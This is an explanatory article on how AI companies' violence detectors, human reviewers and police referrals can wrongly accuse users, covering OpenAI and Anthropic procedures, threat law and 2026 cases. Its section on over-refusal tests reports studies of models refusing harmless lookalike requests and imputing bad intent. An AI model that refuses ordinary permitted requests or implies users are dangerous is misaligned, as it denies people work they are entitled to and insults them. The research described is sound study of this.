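# The costs of wrongly treating users as dangerous

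## How a message becomes a report about a person

AI companies, social platforms and schools use software called violence detectors to scan what people write. A violence detector scores a text for signs that the writer threatens, plans or promotes violence. If the score is high enough, the software flags, or marks, the message, conversation or account for further action, which may be a warning or a ban. In rare cases the action is a referral, meaning that the company reports the user to the police without a request from the state.

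The aim is to stop attacks before they happen, and some attackers do write about their plans. But people also write about killing when drafting a thriller, quoting a film or cursing a landlord. A flag on a message whose writer poses no danger is a false alarm. If the company then bans that writer for violence or reports them to the police, it has made a false accusation. How often that happens depends partly on the software and partly on how the company's staff handle flags.

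OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, described its procedure in a post titled *Our commitment to community safety* on April 28, 2026. Software flags a piece of text, then a person reviews the flag and can dismiss it or ban the user. Some cases go on to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A software rating of a piece of text can therefore lead to a police report about a person.

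### From the detector to the police

Suppose a man types "I'm going to kill my brother" into ChatGPT. Software processes the sentence first. OpenAI lists among its tools classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a question in stages before answering. It also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises a known file by its digital fingerprint. In its European Union transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described one such classifier, a version of its moderation software that checked whether text or images fell under headings such as harassment, self-harm or violence. "Violence" here describes the text. The man's sentence belongs under that heading whether it opens a short story or follows a quarrel about a car, and no one could tell which from the sentence alone.

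The systems also analyse users' behaviour, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT itself to pick up warning signs that appear only across a long conversation or several conversations. This wider context can make a harmless writer look less suspicious or more so. Earlier messages may make it clear that the brother is a character in a novel, but they may also include weeks of questions about knives and alibis, which a crime novelist might ask for research and a murderer might ask for planning.

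Most people whose messages the software flags face only small consequences. OpenAI writes on its help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that the typical result is a warning or a blocked reply, and that it reserves bans for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances."

When the software flags an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it by reading the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, under rules that limit their access and bind them to confidentiality. OpenAI says it has staff do this because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance." A reviewer can dismiss the flag if the earlier messages contain three chapters of a novel, but has little to go on if there is only the one sentence. Staff can learn from the conversation whether the man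 has a brother, owns a gun or has ever hurt anyone only if he happened to mention it, and what he typed may be untrue.

Even a dismissed flag reduces the user's privacy, because a stranger has by then read the conversation. People also read conversations for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those chats can include sensitive personal information.

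The reviewer has to decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence, and these questions are easy to confuse. The rules cover threats and intimidation, so a man who uses ChatGPT to write his brother a furious threat that he never means to act on may well have broken them. A ban can then be correct under the rules even if it rests on a mistaken belief that he is dangerous. When staff find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. OpenAI reviews appeals, but it describes no earlier step in which anyone asks the user what he meant.

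Most bans for violence involve only OpenAI and the user. If staff see signs of serious real-world harm, they refer the case for a more detailed investigation, which rates the overall risk by structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this stage for a limited subset of cases and has not published the criteria. It then notifies the police if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. The criteria are flexible and do not require a user to have named a target, a means and a time, because someone planning an attack has no need to tell a chatbot these details. But this flexibility also exposes more harmless users to being reported, because vague, angry remarks lack the same details.

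The threshold has also kept cases from reaching the police. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* that OpenAI blocked the attacker's account before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada but did not alert the police. OpenAI has applied a different rule when only the user is at risk. In August 2025, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

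Police can find out much that the company's staff cannot, by visiting the person's home, talking to relatives and checking for weapons or a criminal record. But they may know only as much about the chat as the company sends them. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case of a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. He is accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13, 2026, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they may not have known whether he was answering the chatbot's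 questions or continuing a story it had helped write, which could matter a good deal.

OpenAI may also be wrong about who is typing. The news site Futurism asked how the company works out a user's location for emergency responders, and how it guards against swatting, in which someone provokes an armed police raid on another person's home. A swatter could pose as the victim and type threats into ChatGPT, and a reviewer who correctly recognized them as threats could still send the police to the wrong person.

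Since April, OpenAI has announced a shorter process in which software acts by itself. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that ChatGPT would become able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If several chats end this way, OpenAI may pause the account. A pause is milder than a ban, but it still rests on a judgment about the user, and OpenAI has not said whether a person checks that judgment first. Since July, parents with linked accounts also receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

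### Four outcomes and the names for them

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The detector flags the message | The detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer poses a real danger** | Correct flag | Missed danger |
| **The writer poses no danger** | False alarm | Harmless message left alone |

The upper row gives recall, the share of real dangers that the detector flags. The lower row gives the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it flags. The first column gives precision, the share of flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all messages or users that pose a real danger, whether or not the detector flags them.

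Precision matters most to someone the software has flagged, because it is the chance that a flagged writer really is dangerous. It depends on the base rate of real threats as well as on recall and the false positive rate. When real threats are very rare, most flags can be false even if the detector is good.

A company can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the score at which its software flags a message. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also flags more harmless messages. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and that the company was tuning the thresholds. Such a change reduces misses but produces more false alarms unless the classifier also improves.

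Human review changes the figures again. If reviewers are good at recognising fiction and idiom, they dismiss many false alarms, and bans are more often correct than flags. A high rate of false alarms at the first step therefore does not prove a high rate of false accusations at the last. Reviewers can do little about dangers the software missed, because they mostly never see those conversations, although OpenAI also accepts reports from people who have seen a shared chat. Flags, bans and referrals each have their own precision, so a precision figure needs to specify which one it measures.

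All of these measures depend on knowing which row of the table a writer belongs in, and often nobody knows. If the police visit the man in the example and his brother is alive a year later, the visit may have prevented a killing, or the man may have been joking. Researchers can test a detector on messages that people have already labelled, but the labels record how the messages read to the labellers, not what the writers went on to do.

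### The known scale and the missing figures

The last step is a referral to law enforcement. OpenAI made more than 200 of these in the third quarter of 2026, a little more than two a day, according to its October 30 post "Community safety report and new protections for teens." The company reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 1.2 billion weekly users in September, in its "DevDay 2026 Recap." Using the September total, that is roughly one referral in the quarter for every six million weekly users.

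Referral is therefore rare, but that does not show that it is accurate. All 200 reports could concern dangerous people, or dozens could concern harmless ones. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots," and, as Rijo notes, linked to two news reports in support. One was about the Brazilian farmer, who denies guilt. According to the dates in that report, he entered custody around June 20, before the third quarter began, so his case cannot be among the 200. The other was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. At best, two cases could illustrate the claim, but they don't show how the other referrals turned out.

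Less is known about the reviewers. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that "a small team" reviewed the conversations of users planning to harm others and could ban accounts. It gave no headcount then or in its April 2026 post. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that had millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and could not keep up with the disturbing material. One member, whom the story calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Such a backlog would make it more likely that a real threat goes unread, and that a hurried reviewer misses earlier messages showing that the user is writing a novel.

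OpenAI has not published the numbers that would show how often it gets it wrong, including the recall, false positive rate and precision of its violence detectors in use, and how many flags its staff read and dismiss. Rijo points out that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the 200 referrals, or separate threats against particular people from broader plots. It also did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not say how many accounts it banned or paused, how many chats it ended, or how it defines the "warning signs" that make ChatGPT answer more cautiously.

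OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months after that. The report is meant to explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to such risks, with anonymised examples and "relevant data," which the company has not specified. Rijo found no commitment to publish counts of referrals by country, bans or chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. Even a fuller count of referrals would not show what share of them were correct. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish what the police found when they followed up the reports, including when they found nothing.

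## How accusing a person differs from refusing a request

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife "so that I can kill my sister." Anthropic wants Claude to withhold the instructions, though Claude may address the wish to kill. The user could be planning a murder, or could be a teenager annoyed with her sister. Someone deciding whether to call the police would have to determine which, but Claude can refuse without knowing, because going without whittling advice does little harm to either.

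An accusation has three features that a plain refusal lacks. It attributes an intent to a person, such as a plan to kill. Someone records it or tells others about it. And it continues to affect the person after the conversation ends, for instance on other accounts, at school or with the police. A response with all three features is an accusation in the full sense, and a false one if the person is harmless. A response with only one or two may still insult or worry a harmless person, but the damage is usually smaller and easier to undo.

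Accusing someone also takes better grounds than refusing them, because a fair accusation needs evidence about that person. A company can justify a refusal by considering everyone who might send the same message. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending it and to look for the best reply to all of them. It says some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use the answer to hurt others. Refusing then leaves 999,999 harmless people without an answer, but the company need not believe anything bad about any of them. If it reported the same million people to the police, it would make 999,999 false accusations to catch one dangerous person.

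### The responses in order

The table orders seven responses by how far a claim about the writer travels.

| Response | What it implies about the writer | Who records it or hears of it | What follows the writer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Nothing | Only the writer | Nothing |
| Refusal that imputes bad motives | Wants to do harm | Only the writer | Nothing |
| Crisis-line message | May be in distress or at risk | Only the writer | Nothing |
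| Ended chat | May be fixating on violence | The company, if it counts ended chats | Possibly a paused account |
| Ban with violence as the stated reason | Threatened, planned or promoted violence | The company | Loss of the account and trouble opening another |
| Notice to a parent or school | May be violent | The parent or school | Whatever the parent or school decides |
| Referral | May soon hurt someone | The police | Possibly a visit, a search or an arrest |

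A plain refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that," makes no claim about the user. The company may store it with the rest of the chat, but it stores harmless chats too. "I won't help you hurt anyone" implies that the user wants to hurt someone, although nobody else hears it.

A crisis-line message also rests on a guess about the user, but it expresses concern instead of blame. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, its rulebook for model behavior, gives the example of a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to express worry and suggest a crisis helpline. If the user is moving out and needs the rope to tie a mattress to a car roof, the guess is wrong, and the user is briefly confused and has to ask again. When a user says only "I want to shoot someone," OpenAI prefers a reply that suggests talking to someone trusted or seeking professional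 support. It rates a flat refusal slightly lower, which makes sense because the user hasn't asked for anything. Anthropic lets users who only want to vent turn off suggestions of professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk.

The chat-ending function that OpenAI announced in October 2026 goes further. Several ended chats can lead to a paused account, so the company has to count them, and each one counts against the user. A ban is a fuller accusation if the company gives violence as the reason, but a ban for spam doesn't imply that the user wants to hurt anyone. The company can also limit its stated reason to a threatening sentence, without calling the user dangerous.

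Notifying a parent or school spreads the claim beyond the company. A parent may recognize at once that the intended victim is a character in the teenager's comic. A school may know less about the pupil and can suspend them. The police can search a home and arrest a suspect, who may then spend weeks in custody, as the Brazilian farmer did.

A claim about a person becomes harder to take back as it spreads to more people. A company can restore an account in minutes, but it cannot make a head teacher forget what it told her. The harm does not necessarily increase as the claim spreads, since a novelist who loses an account with two years of drafts in it may suffer more than a teenager whose parents dismiss an alert.

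### Cases near the line

Suppose software flags a man's account for possible violence, a reviewer dismisses the flag, and the man never hears of it. This is a false alarm rather than a false accusation, because nothing followed from the suspicion. It would become a false accusation if the flag stayed on his account and led another reviewer to ban him months later for a milder remark. The accusation would be just as real if he didn't know about the flag, and he would be unable to answer it.

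A refusal can be polite and still imply guilt. If a screenwriter asks for help with a stabbing scene and the chatbot replies that it understands the anger but that violence is never the answer, the reply implies a violent intent that the writer doesn't have. It falls short of an accusation because nobody records the claim as a finding about the writer or acts on it. It may still hurt, and experiments on users' reactions to refusals can measure how much. For requests that are nearly always innocent, Anthropic suggests that Claude can decline without judgment and acknowledge that this particular user is probably not malicious.

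A stricter mode triggered by earlier messages is harder to classify. After the question about the knife and the sister, Anthropic allows Claude to stay wary for the rest of the interaction, even if the writer claims to have been joking. That wariness rests on a suspicion about the writer, but it ends with the conversation. If a company stored the suspicion and applied it to next week's chats, all three features of an accusation would be present in a mild form, even without a ban or a notice. The writer might see only that the answers had got worse. This case is plausible because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to pick up warning signs across several conversations.

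Whether a stricter answer accuses the user also depends on the reason for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. If a fifteen-year-old gets a more careful answer about knives for that reason, the answer doesn't imply that they might be violent, but an adult who gets the same answer because of last month's chats is being treated as a possible danger.

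### Three ways an accusation can be wrong

An accuser can be mistaken about what the words meant, what the writer intended, or what the writer would have done.

Mistakes about meaning are the easiest to find. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which contains an alarming verb but no threat. A competent reader sees this at once, and in less obvious cases the rest of the conversation often makes the meaning clear.

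In other cases the words have their ordinary meaning, but the writer doesn't intend to act on them. A woman who types "I'm going to kill my husband" after finding the car scratched is using "kill" in its ordinary sense but has no plan to do it. Much of the evidence about her intention is outside the text. Asking her would help but wouldn't settle the question, because someone who meant the threat would also have reason to call it a joke.

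Even a sincere intention doesn't establish what the writer would have done. People lose their nerve, sober up or find that they can't get a gun. Once somebody has stepped in, no one can observe whether the writer would otherwise have attacked.

Suppose a company reports 100 people, the police visit all of them, and none attacks anyone in the following year. Perhaps 30 of them would otherwise have attacked someone, so only 70 visits were needless, or perhaps none would have and all 100 were needless. The record would be the same in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a similar group whom the police left alone, but it would be wrong to ignore credible threats for the sake of a comparison. The users whom the company chose not to report are a poor substitute because its reviewers had already judged them less dangerous.

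What the police find can help show whether a report was right. A loaded gun and a floor plan of a school are strong evidence of intention and make it more likely that the owner would have attacked, though he might still have backed out. If the man who threatened his brother turns out to have no brother, the report was probably wrong about what he meant. The clearest evidence of what someone would have done comes when nobody stops them, as at Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had not alerted the police. Such failures become public, but a needless report can look just like one that prevented an attack. Anyone who judges a company only by known outcomes will therefore see its failures to report more clearly than its needless reports.

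A company can avoid predicting what a person would have done by claiming only that there is a risk, as OpenAI does when it refers users who pose an "imminent and credible risk." A man with a one-in-ten chance of attacking his neighbour is dangerous, even though he would probably never have done it. Reporting him is not a false accusation, because he was dangerous when the company acted. But such a claim is hard to test. A year without an attack doesn't refute it, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. Forecasters can check many days with that forecast and count how often it rained, but a police visit may change whether the man attacks, which is the outcome someone would need to count.

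### What over-refusal tests measure

In programming, killing a process means forcing a running program to stop. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a process in the programming language Python has misunderstood the word "kill". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

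XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, is an influential test of whether models refuse harmless requests. Lu and colleagues describe its safe portion as 250 prompts that look harmful but are not, written by hand and verified by experts. Researchers give a model the prompts and count how many it answers. The test remains in use, and in 2026 researchers studied why models fail it.

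Lu and colleagues trained three fairly small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless lookalikes also rose, to over 20%. The explanation lies in how training on one prompt affects the reply to another:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a harmful prompt used in training, y is a refusal, and x′ is some other prompt. K measures how similarly the two prompts act on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The more similar they are, the more the probability of refusing x′ rises when the model is trained to refuse x. Lu and colleagues found that this similarity was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes throughout training. They then added an earlier training stage that makes the model represent the two groups more differently,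 which reduced over-refusal while largely preserving the refusal of harmful requests.

Kim and Kim traced part of the tendency to refuse safe requests to stock apologies in training data. They took refusals from a safety dataset and separated the apology ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") from the explanation that followed. After training on both parts, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts and declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it answered 71%, and 80% when the explanations named the act. The apologies had apparently taught the model to react to alarming words. Training on explanations that named the act also raised compliance with harmful requests, from 2% to 4% in one test set and from 2% to 5% in another.

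These scores do not measure whether a refusal insults the user. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on explanations replied that doing so was "highly illegal and dangerous." A user who is writing a film may find that more accusatory than a bland apology.

Background noise can also show that a request is harmless. Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *AOR-Bench*, paired harmful-sounding speech with sounds from settings such as kitchens, games and sports that made it innocent. Twelve audio models wrongly refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these requests. A model can have a low rate without having good judgment. GPT-Audio-Mini wrongly refused only 20.2%, but the paper's figures imply that it correctly refused only about a quarter of the same kind of speech when no background sound made it innocent.

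A model could score perfectly on all these tests while the company that runs it falsely accused many of its users. The tests examine the chatbot's replies, while violence detectors and reviewers examine the conversation separately, so a chatbot may answer a question that a detector flags. OpenAI's Model Spec allows for something like this. The model should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI treats any misuse as a matter for its usage policies, under which it can act against the account. A company could even improve its over-refusal score by letting its model answer more freely and relying more on bans and referrals to deal with users it worries about.

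The test questions also differ from the messages that get people banned or reported. Over-refusal tests mostly consist of single requests, while a reviewer may judge months of conversation, and a message like "I'm going to kill my brother" contains no request. Researchers also can't learn much from the tests about mistakes over intention, because whoever labels a prompt has already decided what its writer wants. Lu and colleagues give "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" as an example of a harmful prompt, but a manager who wanted to fire staff they disliked could ask the same thing.

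### What two companies have written about assuming bad intent

Anthropic lists needlessly assuming or citing bad intent among the faults it wants Claude to avoid, along with refusing to engage with fiction and judging a request harmful by its superficial features. To show why, Anthropic imagines 1,000 users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to avoid an accident. Treating them as poisoners would insult them, and the few with bad motives would gain little from information that is easy to find elsewhere. So Claude can probably say which chemicals not to mix and why. Anthropic wants more hesitation if a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas at home, because that wording points more clearly to harm.

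OpenAI has held a similar principle since it published the first Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed assuming the best intentions of users and developers among the model's default behaviours. In the October 27, 2025 version, since revised, OpenAI told the model to read ambiguous requests charitably and not to judge the person asking. For example, someone who types "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of the lawful kind, without a lecture on the crime. When the model refuses, it should not shame the user for asking.

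Intent still matters under these rules if the user states it. A user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre should get the answer, about 4.19 cubic metres. A user who asks for the same figure to help build the bomb and buy enough explosives should get a refusal, because OpenAI regards helping as an implicit endorsement of the plan. This refusal takes the user at their word. It can still be a mistake if the user was joking, but then the user loses only the answer to a calculation.

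Both sets of rules govern what the model does, not what the companies' staff do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior." Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, since Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude can have safeguards of their own. The chatbot can be charitable partly because others are watching for misuse, and they are not bound to be as charitable as the chatbot is in its replies.

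OpenAI also forbids the model from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, the model would violate this rule by asking whether the user really plans to build one. Most people would find the question insulting, and anyone with a real plan could lie. The model can refuse without knowing the user's intent, but a decision to ban or refer someone for violence depends much more on what they meant.

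## What separates a threat from an idiom, a story, a joke or an outburst

Suppose a cashier gets a text from her former boyfriend: "I'll be at your car when your shift ends on Friday, and I'm bringing the bat." He is committing to harm a specific person, and he sent the text for her to read. He also gives a time and a weapon.

Without one of these parts, the words are not a threat. "I hope somebody breaks your legs" is cruel, but it doesn't commit the writer to doing anything. "One of these days I'm going to hurt someone" has no particular target. If the man writes about Friday and the bat in a notebook he keeps in a drawer, he hasn't threatened anyone, although he may be planning an attack. The time and the weapon are less essential, since "I'm going to hurt you" is a threat without either. But they make a threat easier to believe, and the police can check them.

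The notebook shows that there can be a threat without danger, or danger without a threat. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who studied attacks on public figures for the US Secret Service, distinguished between making a threat and posing one. The man who texts the cashier may only want to frighten her, while the man with the notebook may keep quiet because he wants to surprise her. Violence detectors screen for plans as well as threats, so the lack of an audience doesn't clear a writer. The lack of a commitment comes much closer to clearing him, but commitment is also the hardest part to judge from text.

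### What the harmless forms lack

Idioms, stories, jokes and outbursts all lack the commitment, for different reasons.

"If my sister eats my leftovers again, she's dead" is an idiom meaning that the writer will be annoyed. "If my sister talks to the police again, she's dead" has the same grammar, target and verb, but it could be a real threat. Readers can tell the two apart because they know that people sometimes kill over testimony but rarely over leftovers. Software that relies on wording will score them alike. A language model can do better because it has some of the same background knowledge, but it may lack information about what is at stake for this writer.

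In fiction the commitment belongs to a character. "Marta checked the magazine, noted when the guard changed shift and waited for the judge to come out" has a target, a weapon and a time, which is more than many real threats contain. The better a novelist researches such a scene, the more it looks like planning. Role-play with a chatbot is even harder to recognise, because the user often writes as the character. "I raise the gun and step into the courtroom" could come forty messages into an adventure story. Someone who had read the earlier messages would recognise it as fiction, but a detector that scores one message at a time would not have that context.

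A joke can mention a grievance, a target and a newly bought weapon, a combination that someone looking for attackers would take seriously. One example is "My neighbour started the leaf blower at six again. I've ordered a trebuchet." To recognise the joke, the reader has to know that a trebuchet is a medieval siege engine and that people don't use them in disputes over noise. A reviewer at a company also doesn't know the writer's sense of humour, as his friends would. A serious tone isn't strong evidence of a threat either, because deadpan jokes depend on leaving out any sign that they are jokes.

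Venting is the hardest of the four to distinguish from a threat. "He's kept the kids from me again. I could kill him tonight" expresses real anger at a real man and mentions a time, but it doesn't state a decision to act. "Could" describes a feeling, but one verb is weak evidence, since someone who had decided might use it too. The writer also isn't addressing the man she is angry with. A detector that responds to the strength of the anger will flag both venting and threats, because people tend to vent when they are angriest.

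### When the joke or the story is a cover

Any of these explanations can be untrue. Someone who wants advice on an attack can ask for it as a scene in a novel. A reviewer might grow suspicious if the fictional victim has the name and address of the user's former wife, or if the user asks whether a method would work but never whether readers would believe it. Neither sign is conclusive, because novelists use real courthouses and want their plots to be plausible, and a careful attacker can invent a name for the victim.

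A writer's claim that he was only joking is weakest as evidence when he first makes it after the police have arrived. Evidence from before anyone challenged him is more useful, such as the tone of his earlier messages or whether he bought the gun he mentioned.

Some threats are phrased as pleasantries. A man who tells a shopkeeper "Lovely windows, it would be a shame if something happened to them" can later call it a compliment. His sentence contains no violent word, so a detector tuned to violent language may miss it. A remark sincerely meant as a joke can also terrify the person who receives it, so courts have had to decide how much weight to give the speaker's intent and the listener's fear.

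### Three court cases

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court reversed an 18-year-old's conviction for threatening President Lyndon B. Johnson, calling his crude remark political hyperbole. Facing the draft, he had told a rally near the Washington Monument in 1966 that he would not go, and that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J." The Court noted that he was speaking in a political debate and that the crowd had laughed. The remark was also conditional on his induction into the army, which he had vowed would never happen.

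*Chambers v DPP* (2012) concerned a joke on Twitter. In January 2010, snow closed Robin Hood Airport in northern England shortly before a man was due to fly from there. He tweeted that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I'm blowing the airport sky high!!" An airport manager came across the tweet days later. Airport security rated it not credible, but it went to the police, who arrested the man. Magistrates fined him for sending a message of a menacing character.

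The High Court in London quashed the conviction. It held that a message isn't menacing if it would not make the people who receive it, or could reasonably be expected to see it, fearful. The judges noted that the defendant had posted under an account that identified him, and that a bomber would be unlikely to give hundreds of followers more than a week's warning. They also held that the sender must have intended to menace or have recognised the risk of causing fear. Someone who meant the message as a joke, even a bad one, would not normally have that state of mind.

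In the case that led to *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he opened new accounts. One message told her to die, and others suggested that he was watching her. Frightened, she stopped performing and slept badly. A Colorado jury convicted him under a standard that required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the prosecution must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he was aware of a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

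Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that if people can go to prison for words they did not know were frightening, others will avoid lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. The same reasoning applies to violence detectors. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, arguing that the reasonable-person standard protected speech well enough and that the majority had made it harder for victims of threats to get protection.

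None of the three tests depends on whether the speaker would have attacked. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003) the Supreme Court had already held that someone can make a criminal threat without meaning to carry it out. A prankster who terrifies a stranger may therefore be guilty of a crime and still pose no danger. A company that describes him to the police as a likely killer accuses him falsely, even if a court later convicts him of making the threat.

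### When the only listener is a machine

None of these cases involved a message that only software would read. A person alone with a chatbot has no crowd whose laughter could show how others took his words. The chatbot's reply is weak evidence of how a person would have taken them, because its developers train it to respond carefully to talk of killing.

Under the *Chambers* test, much would depend on whether the user could expect a person to see the chat, because a message processed only by software would frighten nobody. A newer English offence, in the Online Safety Act 2023, also requires the sender to intend that an individual who encounters the message will fear the threat, or to be reckless about whether they will. That individual could be a human reviewer but not software.

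Under *Counterman*, a court would ask what the user knew. Someone who sincerely believes that nobody will read the chat isn't aware of a risk that anyone will feel threatened, but a user who has read news stories about companies reporting chats to the police has less basis for that belief. Publicity about referrals could therefore make later users easier to convict for the same words, even if they mean them no more seriously than earlier users did.

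Florida's law on written threats covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person," according to WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022). A prosecutor could argue that the law applies to a chat with Claude because Anthropic's reviewers are able to view it. The defence could reply that typing into a program is closer to writing in a notebook than to sending a threat. Before *Counterman*, three legal experts told WINK News that the law was poorly written and lacked elements that protect constitutional rights.

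It also matters whether the target of the threat runs the chatbot. If a user threatens Anthropic in a chat with Claude, the company can read the message, and the user may even want it to, as if he were shouting into a shop's answering machine. If he threatens his brother, the brother will hear of it only if someone at the company passes it on.

A chat can also be evidence of another crime, and then nobody needs to decide whether it was a threat. *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, describes a case this year in which South Korean police investigating a series of killings with drugs found that the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the lethal risk of mixing drugs with alcohol. The questions threatened nobody, but police treated them as an important sign of intent in the killings.

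Companies don't have to apply any of these legal tests before they report a user. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, allows the company to give personal data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. A company can have good reason to report a chat that breaks no law, such as a private plan for an attack, but it can also report speech that a court would protect.

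### Anthropic's reports to the police in 2026

Three of Anthropic's referrals became public between September and December 2026. In each, the user's words, taken literally, threatened violence. Two of the users said they had been joking, and the third reportedly compared her chats to a diary.

In the earliest known case, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report and published its story on September 4. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the user wrote on a Friday afternoon in August, and Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson told the Standard, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." The user told the Standard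 that he had been joking. He had not been arrested or charged by September 4, and no later arrest or charge appears to have become public.

Accounts differ on when the call to the police took place. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* dates it to "last year." August 2026 is more likely, because Brinsa gives the day and hour of the call and places the Florida messages of September 26 six weeks after the user's threat.

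The police apparently had to judge the man without reading what he wrote. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic told them that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but gave them no transcripts. Boguslaw, in a critical article for *The American Prospect*, writes that the company refused to show them the messages, citing internal policy. The exact words could matter a good deal. The man reportedly said he had Amodei "in his sights," a phrase close to the one in *Watts*, but he attached no known condition to it and claimed to have the rifle already. On that description, his words were nearer to a threat than the draft protester's. A summary can't replace the surrounding messages, which might make the joke obvious or implausible.

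Anthropic had some grounds for worry beyond the chat. Days later, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed, as Brinsa recounts from the Standard and The Wall Street Journal. Brinsa does not link this man to the Claude user. He criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who decides on a referral, how fast or at what threshold, but he does not object to the referrals themselves. The company also told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," according to Boguslaw. Such tracking could show whether a single remark is part of a pattern, but a harmless critic of the company could also be tracked.

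A Florida arrest report quotes messages that a woman allegedly sent at 5:10 a.m. on September 26 and 1:07 a.m. on September 27, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). In the first, she said she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and in the second, that she had got a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's software flagged the statements and that a human review team read them because they were so severe, then reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

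Sheriff Carmine Marceno told WINK News that the woman later said she uses AI like a "diary." If so, she may have been recording a feeling and expected no one to read it. But Marceno is relaying her remark, and he heads the office that she allegedly threatened and that investigated and arrested her. Her lawyer might put it differently. The remark also wouldn't settle what she intended, since people record plans in diaries as well as feelings. The mention of a new gun, if true, suggests she had the means to carry out a threat. But most adults in Florida can legally buy a gun, and the public accounts don't establish whether she had one.

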